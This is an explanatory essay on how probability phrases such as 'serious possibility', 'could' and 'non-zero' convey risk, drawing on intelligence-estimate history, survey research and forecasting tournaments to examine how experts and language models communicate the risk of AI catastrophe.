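# Words or numbers for the risk of AI catastrophe

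## The phrase "serious possibility" and how AI catastrophe is described today

People can express how likely they think an event is with a number, such as 10%, or with a probability phrase, such as "unlikely", "could" or "serious possibility". Warnings about AI catastrophe use both. AI catastrophe means an outcome of AI development as bad as human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Some researchers and executives give a percentage, which insiders call their p(doom). Others call the risk "non-zero" or "serious" and decline to give a number. Research on how readers understand such phrases goes back to an American intelligence report of 1951.

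### An estimate about Yugoslavia

In early 1951 officials in Washington feared that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin three years before. On 20 March the CIA issued NIE 29-51, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. NIE 29-51 said it was impossible to determine which course the Kremlin was likely to adopt, but that military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states meant an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

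Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates when it oversaw the estimate, recounted the reaction in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had meant by "serious possibility". Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. Their lowest answer was 20 to 80 and their highest was 80 to 20.

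One member thought an attack was a quarter as likely as no attack, another thought it was four times as likely, and both had approved the same sentence. Kent wrote that this shook him more than the State Department's misreading had. The board members disagreed even about whether an attack was more likely than not, and the phrase was vague enough that none of them had noticed. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on the earlier ones. His figures are slightly uncertain because he was recalling conversations from almost fourteen years earlier, and his colleagues had named their odds only after the text was out. Still, faulty memory can't easily explain the pattern of disagreement.

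On 4 May 1951 the agencies published a follow-up, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which listed new developments: Bulgarian units had moved towards the Yugoslav border, jets had appeared at satellite airfields, and food rationing suggested stockpiling. The reviewers concluded that these developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier finding, and they repeated the phrase "serious possibility", again without odds. A reader who had taken the phrase to mean 20% could not tell whether the reviewers now meant 25%, 50% or still 20%. The attack never came, but this did not show that the estimate had been wrong, because "serious possibility" could mean 20% or 80%.

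Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a similar phrase before the Bay of Pigs invasion. In February 1961 they reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and reported that it had "a fair chance" of ultimate success. According to Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, the officers who did the review had put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Chiefs did not pass on that figure. We can't know whether President Kennedy would have cancelled the landing if he had seen it, but he would have known how likely the reviewers thought success was.

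### Numbers and phrases for AI catastrophe

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%, the entrepreneur Elon Musk at around 20% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

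These figures had circulated for years among people who follow AI closely, and they reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post in which he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside compared it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

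In its explainer on the affair, Axios turned Hubinger's "over 10%" into a phrase, telling readers that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The phrase is accurate but loses nearly all the content of Hubinger's statement. Most sceptics would disagree with "over 10%", but only someone who thinks extinction is impossible would disagree with "non-zero", which also covers a one-in-a-billion chance.

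Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called the risk "non-zero". In August 2026 his colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune magazine "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, also quotes her as saying that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Ibrahim evidently takes the danger seriously, but a reader cannot tell from "not zero" how likely she thinks it is.

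Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he describes himself as an optimist. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic and the founder of AMI Labs, says that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers can learn something from this comparison if they already have an estimate of the probability of nuclear war and LeCun's estimate is similar.

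The most widely cited warning contains no expression of likelihood. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement for researchers and executives to sign. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) quotes its opening: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Amodei and Ibrahim both signed it. Amodei has since said 25% and Ibrahim "not zero". Both answers are compatible with the statement, which ranks the problem by importance without giving a probability. This probably helped to gather signatures, but it also means that the list of signatories is not evidence of a shared estimate.

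Official assessments have the further problem of summarizing many experts' views at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, sorted experts into those who consider loss of control implausible, those who consider it likely, and those who see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because of its severity. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeated that opinion "varies greatly" but described only two camps, one that finds such scenarios implausible and one that views them as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The new summary has no separate camp for experts who think loss of control is likely. Some experts may have changed their minds, or the writers may have merged two groups to save space. Neither passage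 gives a probability, so a reader comparing the editions is in much the same position as a reader of the two Yugoslavia estimates.

The phrase "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" mixes likelihood with severity. A 1% chance of extinction merits attention, and so does a 60% chance of a serious accident. Because the phrase is a conclusion about what to do, a reader cannot infer a probability from it without knowing how the expert weighs the harm.

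### What a probability means here, and five ways to give one

When a casino manager says that a bet wins 25% of the time, the figure summarises a long run of similar bets. No one has observed a long run of civilisations that built advanced AI, so Amodei's 25% cannot be that kind of frequency. It is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly he expects the event given what he knows. The standard term for such a figure is "subjective probability", which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use in the title of *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

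Comparing a degree of belief with a lottery can give it an exact meaning. Imagine an urn with 100 balls, 25 of them red. A person whose degree of belief in an event is 25% would be indifferent between winning a prize if a blindly drawn ball is red and winning the same prize if the event occurs. The person would prefer to bet on the urn if it held more red balls, and on the event if it held fewer. Nobody could collect a prize for human extinction, so in that case the comparison only measures how strongly the person expects it. Degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must sum to 1. If one event always involves another, it can't be more probable than the other, so a person's probability for extinction caused by AI can't exceed their probability for AI catastrophe as a whole. Similarly, the probability that something happens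 by 2100 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2035.

People often say that no scientific method can determine the odds of an AI doomsday. On this view they are right, but they still have some belief about how likely it is. Hinton calls his estimate a gut feeling, but a gut feeling of 10% to 20% is still different from one of 0.1%, and a listener may want to know which one he has. He is conceding that he lacks confidence in the estimate. Confidence is how well founded a judgement is, which is separate from likelihood. Someone may be very sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and quite unsure of a 50% estimate about a war.

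A speaker who has some degree of belief can answer the question "how likely?" in five ways.

- A point estimate is a single number, such as Amodei's 25% or Yampolskiy's 99.99%.
- A range has two ends, like Hinton's 10% to 20%. Hubinger's "over 10%" has a floor and no ceiling, and so fits a person at 11% and a person at 90%.
- A defined phrase is one whose numerical range its users have published. Kent's response to the Yugoslavia affair was a short list of phrases with odds attached.
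- An undefined phrase has no published range. "Not zero" and "actually pretty high" belong here, as do the "very low" ratings in Anthropic's risk reports.
- Silence leaves likelihood out altogether, as the Center for AI Safety did in its sentence.

Real statements often combine several of these. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people create superintelligence before alignment methods become sturdier, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". If that happens, Christiano continued, "most people could die". Axios rightly quotes the passage as a warning about doom, but a reader who wants a probability of mass death from it needs three numbers: the chance that someone builds such a system without the alignment work, the chance of losing control in that case, and the chance that most people then die. Christiano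 gives nothing for the first, "I expect" for the second, and "could" for the third. A reader could defensibly take "I expect" to mean 80% and "could" to mean 20%, in which case the last two steps multiply to 16%, or take them to mean 95% and 50%, in which case the result is nearly 48%.

### How likely, and how likely is what?

A forecast can be vague about the probability or about the event, and people who ask for a number are usually thinking only of the first kind of vagueness. "A 10% chance of doom" gives a precise probability but leaves the event almost as vague as "serious possibility" left the odds. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

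Amodei's statement leaves much room for interpretation. He gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". Taken literally, these figures leave no probability for a middling future in which AI brings large benefits, large harms and no catastrophe. He is very unlikely to have meant that. Either he was including middling futures in one of the two groups or he was speaking loosely. In both cases, nobody else can tell exactly which outcomes the precise-looking 25% covers.

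The word "catastrophic" also varies in meaning. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), an account of an interview with Hassabis, "catastrophic outcomes" refers to cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure, which he thought were probably almost happening already. A reader who applied that meaning to his "non-zero" would badly misunderstand him. "Loss of control" is ambiguous too. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, in scenarios that vary in severity up to human extinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* states that an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic.

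The event being forecast also includes a deadline. Hubinger's figure is for the next decade, while Royle gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as a figure for extinction within three decades. The two figures sound similar, but Hubinger's is at least as high as the low end of Hinton's range and covers a third of the time. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is usually quoted without a date.

Forecasting researchers try to remove this vagueness by defining the event before they ask anyone for a number. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the strictest example. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts and eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined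 as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a world where a few billion people live on under AI systems that hold all power, an outcome many people would call doom.

Over eight weeks of reading, calls and written argument, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An earlier and larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, asked 169 people about similar dangers. It found a smaller gap in the same direction, and Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's forecasts much there either. Rose Hadshar's account, written with the organisers, gives the tournament's medians for a less extreme event, AI killing more than 10% of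 humanity. The table compares the studies.

| Event and deadline | Less worried group (median) | More worried group (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, 2023 project, first forecast | 0.10% (skeptics) | 25% (concerned) | 250 |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) | about 8 |
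| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, 2022 tournament | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (domain experts) | about 6 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years, 2023 project | 30% (skeptics) | 40% (concerned) | 1.3 |

The organisers recruited people for their disagreement, so the 250-fold gap in the first row doesn't represent the state of expert opinion. Comparisons within each study are more informative. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median was more than five times higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a cluster of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population through misaligned AI and a severe fall in human well-being. On that question, two groups that had differed by a factor of more than a hundred came close to agreeing. Summarising the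 table as "Experts put the risk anywhere between 0.1% and 40%" would be accurate but useless, because most of that range comes from differences in the questions.

Track records do not yet show whether to believe superforecasters or domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. In 2026 the institute put the mass-death question to a new panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It again set the threshold at the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, and it asked separately about a catastrophe from any source and one that AI directly causes.

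Phrases would also have hidden the disagreement between skeptics and concerned experts in the 2023 project. Many of the skeptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote, and another saw no reason for policy to differ if the chance of 60% of humanity dying were 25% rather than 1%. If the organisers had asked for words, a skeptic at 0.12% and a concerned expert at 20% could both have written "too high", and a reader would have seen agreement, much as Kent's board did.

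### Communication and accountability

We can judge any of these statements by whether it tells readers what the speaker believes and whether anyone can later hold the speaker to it. The chairman of the Policy Planning Staff couldn't tell what "serious possibility" meant and had to ask. Kent suspected that writers like such phrases partly because they seem definite and yet absolve the writer of responsibility.

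Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" within a decade helps readers understand what he expects more than it helps them check whether his judgement is good. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong, since someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks survival nine times as likely as extinction, and if humanity is gone, no one will be left to check. "Not zero" is less useful, because even a long series of such forecasts about events that people survive would never show whether the speaker's judgement was good.

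## How far readers differ over the same phrase

Kent discovered the problem by asking a few colleagues about one phrase. Researchers have since asked hundreds of people at a time to put numbers on dozens of phrases. People agree fairly well about what "probably" and "unlikely" mean, but much less about "possible", "could" and "serious possibility", the kind of wording that warnings about AI rely on heavily.

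### Surveys of analysts, forecasters and the public

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark, 1964) reports a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts saw 41 expressions and the policy officers saw a shorter list. For each expression, they chose a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, or marked "Not Applicable". Wark counted respondents as agreeing on an expression if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard.

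| Phrase | Analysts: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers: most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% | 10% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
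| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Even people who wrote or read intelligence estimates for a living disagreed widely about what "serious possibility" meant. The answers that Wark treated as significant ran from 25% to 95%, and the analysts' answers had two peaks. Policy officers usually chose lower numbers than analysts, but for this phrase their most common answer was higher, at 70%. That was also far above what Kent's questioner at the State Department had understood by it.

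The row of 50s in the middle of the table probably makes agreement look closer than it was. When someone marked several figures, Wark recorded their mean. Kent thought "possible" could cover anything from 10% to 90%, and Wark notes that this answer would have gone into the results as 50. So the 50s combine people who took "could" to mean roughly even odds with people who thought it conveyed almost nothing about the odds.

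Later surveys covered other professions. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977) refers to a survey of NATO officers. In 1982 Ruth Beyth-Marom studied political forecasters and sorted 19 terms into seven numerical ranges that could serve as a standard vocabulary. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that her forecasters disagreed more about most phrases when they saw them in a particular context than when they saw them alone. If that holds generally, surveys of phrases without context understate how much the readers of a real report disagree.

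The most optimistic results come from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average answer changed only modestly from one group to another, which Mosteller and Youtz took as a sign that an official list of meanings might work. Their main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

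Individual readers can disagree about a phrase even when its average reading is stable. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways and got consistent results, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain much of the difference between readers. Individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Two audiences can both average 70% for "likely" while each contains people at 50% and 95%.

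In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Just over half the participants were in Australia. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. The standard deviation of the best estimates, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was about 13 points for "likely" and "very likely" and about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The average reading of "unlikely" was 29%, so a reader one standard deviation below the average took it to mean 8% and a reader one above took it to mean 50%. A quarter of the participants saw an official numerical range beside each phrase, so people without that help probably differed more.

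Readers differ more over negative phrases such as "unlikely" than over positive ones. This complicates the AI debate, because people who doubt that catastrophe will happen tend to use negative phrases. Wintle and colleagues suggest that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, so they get less practice matching "unlikely" to a frequency.

### A phrase as a curve

Asking for one number also simplifies what a single reader has in mind. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean about 15% would probably accept it for 10% or 20% too, but less readily for 3% or 35%. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) represents this with a membership function. For one person and one phrase, the function gives each probability a value from 0, if the phrase doesn't describe it at all, to 1, if the phrase describes it perfectly.

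To find these values, the researchers showed people pairs of spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose size represented a probability. Participants judged which of the two probabilities a phrase described better, and by how much. The researchers turned each person's judgements into a curve. They then showed participants one spinner with two phrases and asked which phrase fitted better. The curves predicted these answers, which is good evidence that they measured what the phrases meant to each person.

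Wintle and colleagues used a simpler version that needs only three numbers per reader. It draws a straight line up from the lowest acceptable probability to the best one, and another down to the highest:

- between the lowest and the best, fit = (p − lowest) ÷ (best − lowest)
- between the best and the highest, fit = (highest − p) ÷ (highest − best)

Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, see a laboratory call AI catastrophe "unlikely". Anna thinks the word covers 2% to 30% and fits 10% best. Ben thinks it covers 10% to 45% and fits 30% best. For a probability of 20%, Anna's value is (30 − 20) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5, and Ben's is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5.

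| Probability | Fit for Anna | Fit for Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

These values measure fit, not probability. Anna's 0.5 at 20% means only that "unlikely" describes 20% half as well as it describes 10%. Suppose a phrase describes a probability adequately when the fit is at least 0.5. Anna then accepts "unlikely" for anything from 6% to 20%, and Ben accepts it for anything from 20% to 37.5%, so they overlap only at 20%. Ben would think the laboratory had used the wrong word if it meant 5%, and Anna would think so if it meant 35%.

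The average in the last column is flat from 10% to 30%, so anyone who saw only that column would conclude that readers have no favourite number in that range, although Anna and Ben each have one. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, call such averages meaningless. That seems too strong if the aim is to choose an official range that suits as many readers as possible, as it was when Wintle and colleagues averaged their curves. But an average curve is a poor guide to how any particular person will read a sentence.

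Real curves differ in shape as well as position. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, about two thirds of the curves for "unlikely" had a peak, like Anna's and Ben's. Another quarter fell steadily as the probability rose, so the word fitted the lowest probabilities best. "Unlikely" is therefore an excellent description of a 0.1% chance of extinction for someone with a falling curve, but a misleading one for someone whose curve peaks at 20%.

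### Differences between people and within one person

All this disagreement might be noise. If people gave a different number each time they answered, a survey would find a large spread even if everyone understood the phrases the same way.

Rapoport and colleagues tested this by measuring curves for 20 graduate students in two sessions, generally a day or two apart. The correlation between a student's values in the two sessions averaged 0.86, so the curves were fairly stable. But curves for the same phrase differed substantially between students. For "possible", most students' curves peaked in the middle, while some rose with the probability and others fell. The researchers tested "possible" only between 32% and 77%, so their curves don't show how well the word fits the low probabilities that many people give for AI catastrophe.

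A 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten provides contrary evidence. Twenty people described 11 spinner probabilities on several occasions, using 111 distinct phrases between them. In about half of the cases, the probabilities that one person described with a phrase varied more than the phrase's typical use varied from person to person.

I think the two results are compatible because a person can use a phrase vaguely but consistently. Someone who calls both a 65% chance and an 80% chance "likely" adds to the within-person variation in the 1988 experiment, but may mean the same thing by "likely" every time. A phrase can also cover a wide range for one person. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible".

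When people translate phrases into numbers, as readers of a risk report must, their answers usually differ more from one another's than one person's answers vary over time. Lichtenstein and Newman found this in 1967, as did Beyth-Marom in 1982 and Brun and Teigen in 1988. If people's meanings are stable, a journalist who once asks an executive what "unlikely" means to them learns something about that executive's later statements too. But the evidence for stability covers days or weeks, and an executive may have reasons to change the way they talk that a student judging spinners in an experiment does not.

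Wallsten and Budescu describe two experiments in which people generally took a verbal forecast to mean a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster intended. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and calls it "unlikely" should therefore expect many listeners to assume a higher number.

### Why people rarely notice

Brun and Teigen asked physicians to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that they thought would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of the interpretations. In 1994, Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson repeated the exercise with auditors and 23 phrases, and the ranges contained only 56%.

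The physicians and auditors expected some disagreement over what a phrase meant, but their ranges were much too narrow to capture the actual disagreement. Both groups were judging members of their own profession, whose usage they had every chance to learn. Wark also found that some offices in the intelligence agencies departed from the general consensus even on phrases that most people agreed about. None of these groups were AI researchers, but I see no reason to expect researchers to do better when they read each other's risk assessments.

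People have little chance to discover in ordinary conversation that they understand a phrase differently. If one person says that an event is "possible" and means 10%, and another hears 50%, they can discuss it and agree that it deserves attention without either having to state a number. Wallsten and Budescu call this an "illusion of communication". Repeated events could correct it, since someone who hears "rain is likely" every week can count how often it rains, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

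### How language models read the phrases

Many people now read risk documents through summaries written by language models, so the numbers that models assign to phrases matter too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases. They repeated each question ten times per model and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

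The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do, and almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They read most of the other phrases as somewhat more probable than people do. The models disagreed most over "possible", both with each other and with people. They averaged about 51% for it, while people averaged about 37%. People tend to split between a reading near zero and one near 50%, so the 37% average describes neither group.

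A second experiment tested whether each model converted between numbers and phrases consistently. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average difference of 25 points, and four models, all small, did worse than that.

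An average error of 4.5 points is good for a forecast of 60%, but it would be a serious problem for a forecast of 1% if errors near the bottom of the scale are similarly large. The experiment used whole percentages from across the scale, so it did not test how models handle a number like 0.1%.

When asked to explain their answers, most models became more consistent individually but agreed less with each other. Several of the larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much more variable answers about "possible." Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining may have brought up more than one of the meanings people give the word, though they didn't test this directly.

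A summary can seem faithful to a report and still change the risk that readers infer. The average human probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" that Petridis and colleagues used add up to 85%, not 100%. Suppose a report calls catastrophe "unlikely" and a summary says humanity will "likely" avoid it. An average reader who subtracts from 100 would infer a risk 15 points higher from the summary than from the report. For the models, the gap is only about 4 points, so the two sentences would differ less in meaning for a model than for a human reader.

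Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues discuss, found that language models read a phrase as meaning a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to, and that this bias was much larger in models than in people. If the effect extends to forecasts about AI, two models that differ over how dangerous AI is could read different probabilities into the same sentence of a report.

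Older models seem to have been further from human readings. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. Of 17 phrases, 11 differed significantly for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median. The two studies used different human data and different prompts, so they can't show how much of the change is real improvement. In both, the researchers asked about individual phrases and never had a model summarise a risk report, where a misreading would do most harm.

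### "Could", "serious risk" and "non-zero"

Of the expressions people use about AI catastrophe, "could" has the most direct evidence of how readers interpret it. About 60% of Wark's analysts took it to mean a chance between 40% and 60%, and the rest placed it outside that range. Writers may well mean a lower chance. In one exercise, an intelligence analyst reread his own article, which said that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week", and said he had meant a chance of about 30%. A reader who takes Paul Christiano's "most people could die" to mean even odds shares the most common interpretation in the survey, but has no good grounds for thinking Christiano meant that.

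Wark, Wintle and colleagues, and Petridis and colleagues did not test "serious risk". The closest phrase with data is "serious possibility", which readers placed anywhere from 25% to 95%. I expect readers to differ at least as much over "serious risk", because "serious" may describe the probability, as in "a serious contender", or the harm, as in "a serious injury". Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance can sincerely call it a serious risk, but few people would call it a serious possibility.

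They did not test "non-zero" either. It literally means almost the same as "possible", so readers might split in the same way, with some taking it to mean "barely above zero" and others a real chance. But because "non-zero" mentions a number, most readers might place it near the bottom of the scale. An inexpensive survey could show how readers interpret it.

Even the phrases with good agreement are poorly suited to this subject, because agreement to within 10 points means little when the probabilities are small. Wark's respondents agreed that "some slight chance" means 0% to 20%. That range includes the final medians of both the skeptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Wark's form also didn't allow an answer between 0% and 10%.

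Adding "very" doesn't help much. Mosteller and Youtz found that, as a rough rule, a modifier such as "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means 10%. If each additional "very" had the same effect, it would take eight of them to get below 0.1%.

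## How severity, base rates and wording shift what a phrase conveys

Most surveys of probability phrases present each phrase on its own, but a real warning applies the phrase to a particular event, and people read it differently depending on the event. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen once told a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and a top prize of $1,000. He asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", and 80% of them wrote $1,000. When he changed the wording to "it is almost impossible to win ...", they wrote $1,000 again. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, used the exercise to ask whether the two phrases can mean almost the same thing. A single ticket has a 0.1% chance of the top prize, which is close to the skeptics' final median of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe in the 2023 project.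 A skeptic with that forecast could sincerely call catastrophe either "possible" or "almost impossible".

### How common the event seems

An event's base rate is how often events of that kind happen. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox tested whether base rates affect how people read a phrase. They first asked professional weather forecasters to interpret phrases in medical situations. In a second experiment, students read forecasts with matching content about events that a separate group had judged more or less probable.

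People gave much higher numbers for "possible", and for stronger terms such as "usually", when the event was common. The base rate made much less difference to low terms such as "rarely". In the second experiment the answers looked like some kind of average of the phrase's meaning and the base rate, which we can write as:

reading = w × (meaning of the phrase alone) + (1 − w) × (base rate)

Here w is the weight the reader gives to the phrase, from 0 to 1. If w is 0.5 and a reader takes "possible" on its own to mean 40%, the reader will understand it as 50% for an event that happens 60% of the time, but as 21% for an event that happens 2% of the time. For "rarely", w would be closer to 1.

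Averaging like this can be a mistake, because a forecaster who calls something "likely" has presumably already allowed for the base rate, and the reader then counts it twice. But it can also be sensible for a word as vague as "possible", because the base rate helps the reader guess which part of the word's range the speaker means. Vagueness doesn't fully explain the results, though, because people's readings of "usually", which is less vague, also moved a lot.

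AI has never caused human extinction, so readers have no base rate and probably fall back on their own opinion. With the same weights, a reader who puts the risk at 0.1% would take "possible" to mean about 20%, and one who puts it at 30% would take it to mean 35%. Each would attribute the number to the speaker, although half the weight is on the reader's own prior opinion. If the result carries over to AI, that opinion affects the reading of "unlikely" less than that of "possible" or "could".

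### How bad the outcome would be

In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. The answers depended on how severe and how common people thought the condition was. Context also had strong effects that neither factor explained.

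The effect of severity is hard to study using illnesses because more severe illnesses are usually rarer. If people read a higher probability into a phrase when the outcome is severe, and a lower one when it is rare, the two effects can cancel out. A researcher who compared only skin cancer with warts might see no difference and wrongly conclude that severity doesn't matter.

In three experiments on environmental risks, Harris and Corner (2011) varied how much harm an event would do without changing how common it was. People took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the harm was greater. This is better evidence for the severity effect than the medical comparisons, because differences in rarity can't mask or produce the effect.

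Tact may be part of the reason. Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often recognise the understatement. A patient who expects doctors to soften bad news will assume the risk is higher than the phrase suggests. Readers may also lean towards a higher number because underestimating a grave danger does more harm than overestimating it.

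Another explanation is that speakers warn more readily of grave harms, and that readers treat a warning as a sign of real danger. But speakers' readiness to warn can also lower the probability a phrase conveys. People will mention a 1% chance of death when they wouldn't mention a 1% chance of a headache, so a reader who knows this should take "a chance of death" to mean a lower probability than "a chance of a headache".

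For AI, whether readers adjust a stated risk up or down may depend on who is speaking. When a company calls the risk from its own product "low", readers who suspect it of playing down the danger will adjust upwards, as patients do, while those who think a researcher is exaggerating to get attention will adjust downwards. The experiments concerned illness and environmental damage, so they don't show how large either adjustment would be for human extinction.

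### "A small probability" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this in 1999 with a story about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. They told one group there was "some possibility" the treatment would help, and nearly everyone advised Marianne to try it. They told another it was "quite uncertain" the treatment would help, and only a third recommended it. Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. When a third group received only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

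Teigen calls this property of phrases directionality. "Some possibility" draws attention to the treatment working, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to it not working. Directionality is separate from how good or bad the outcome is. "A high risk of death" is directionally positive because it draws attention to death occurring. Researchers find a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ...". People who focus on the flood give a reason for it, such as a nearby river, and people who focus on its absence give a reason against it.

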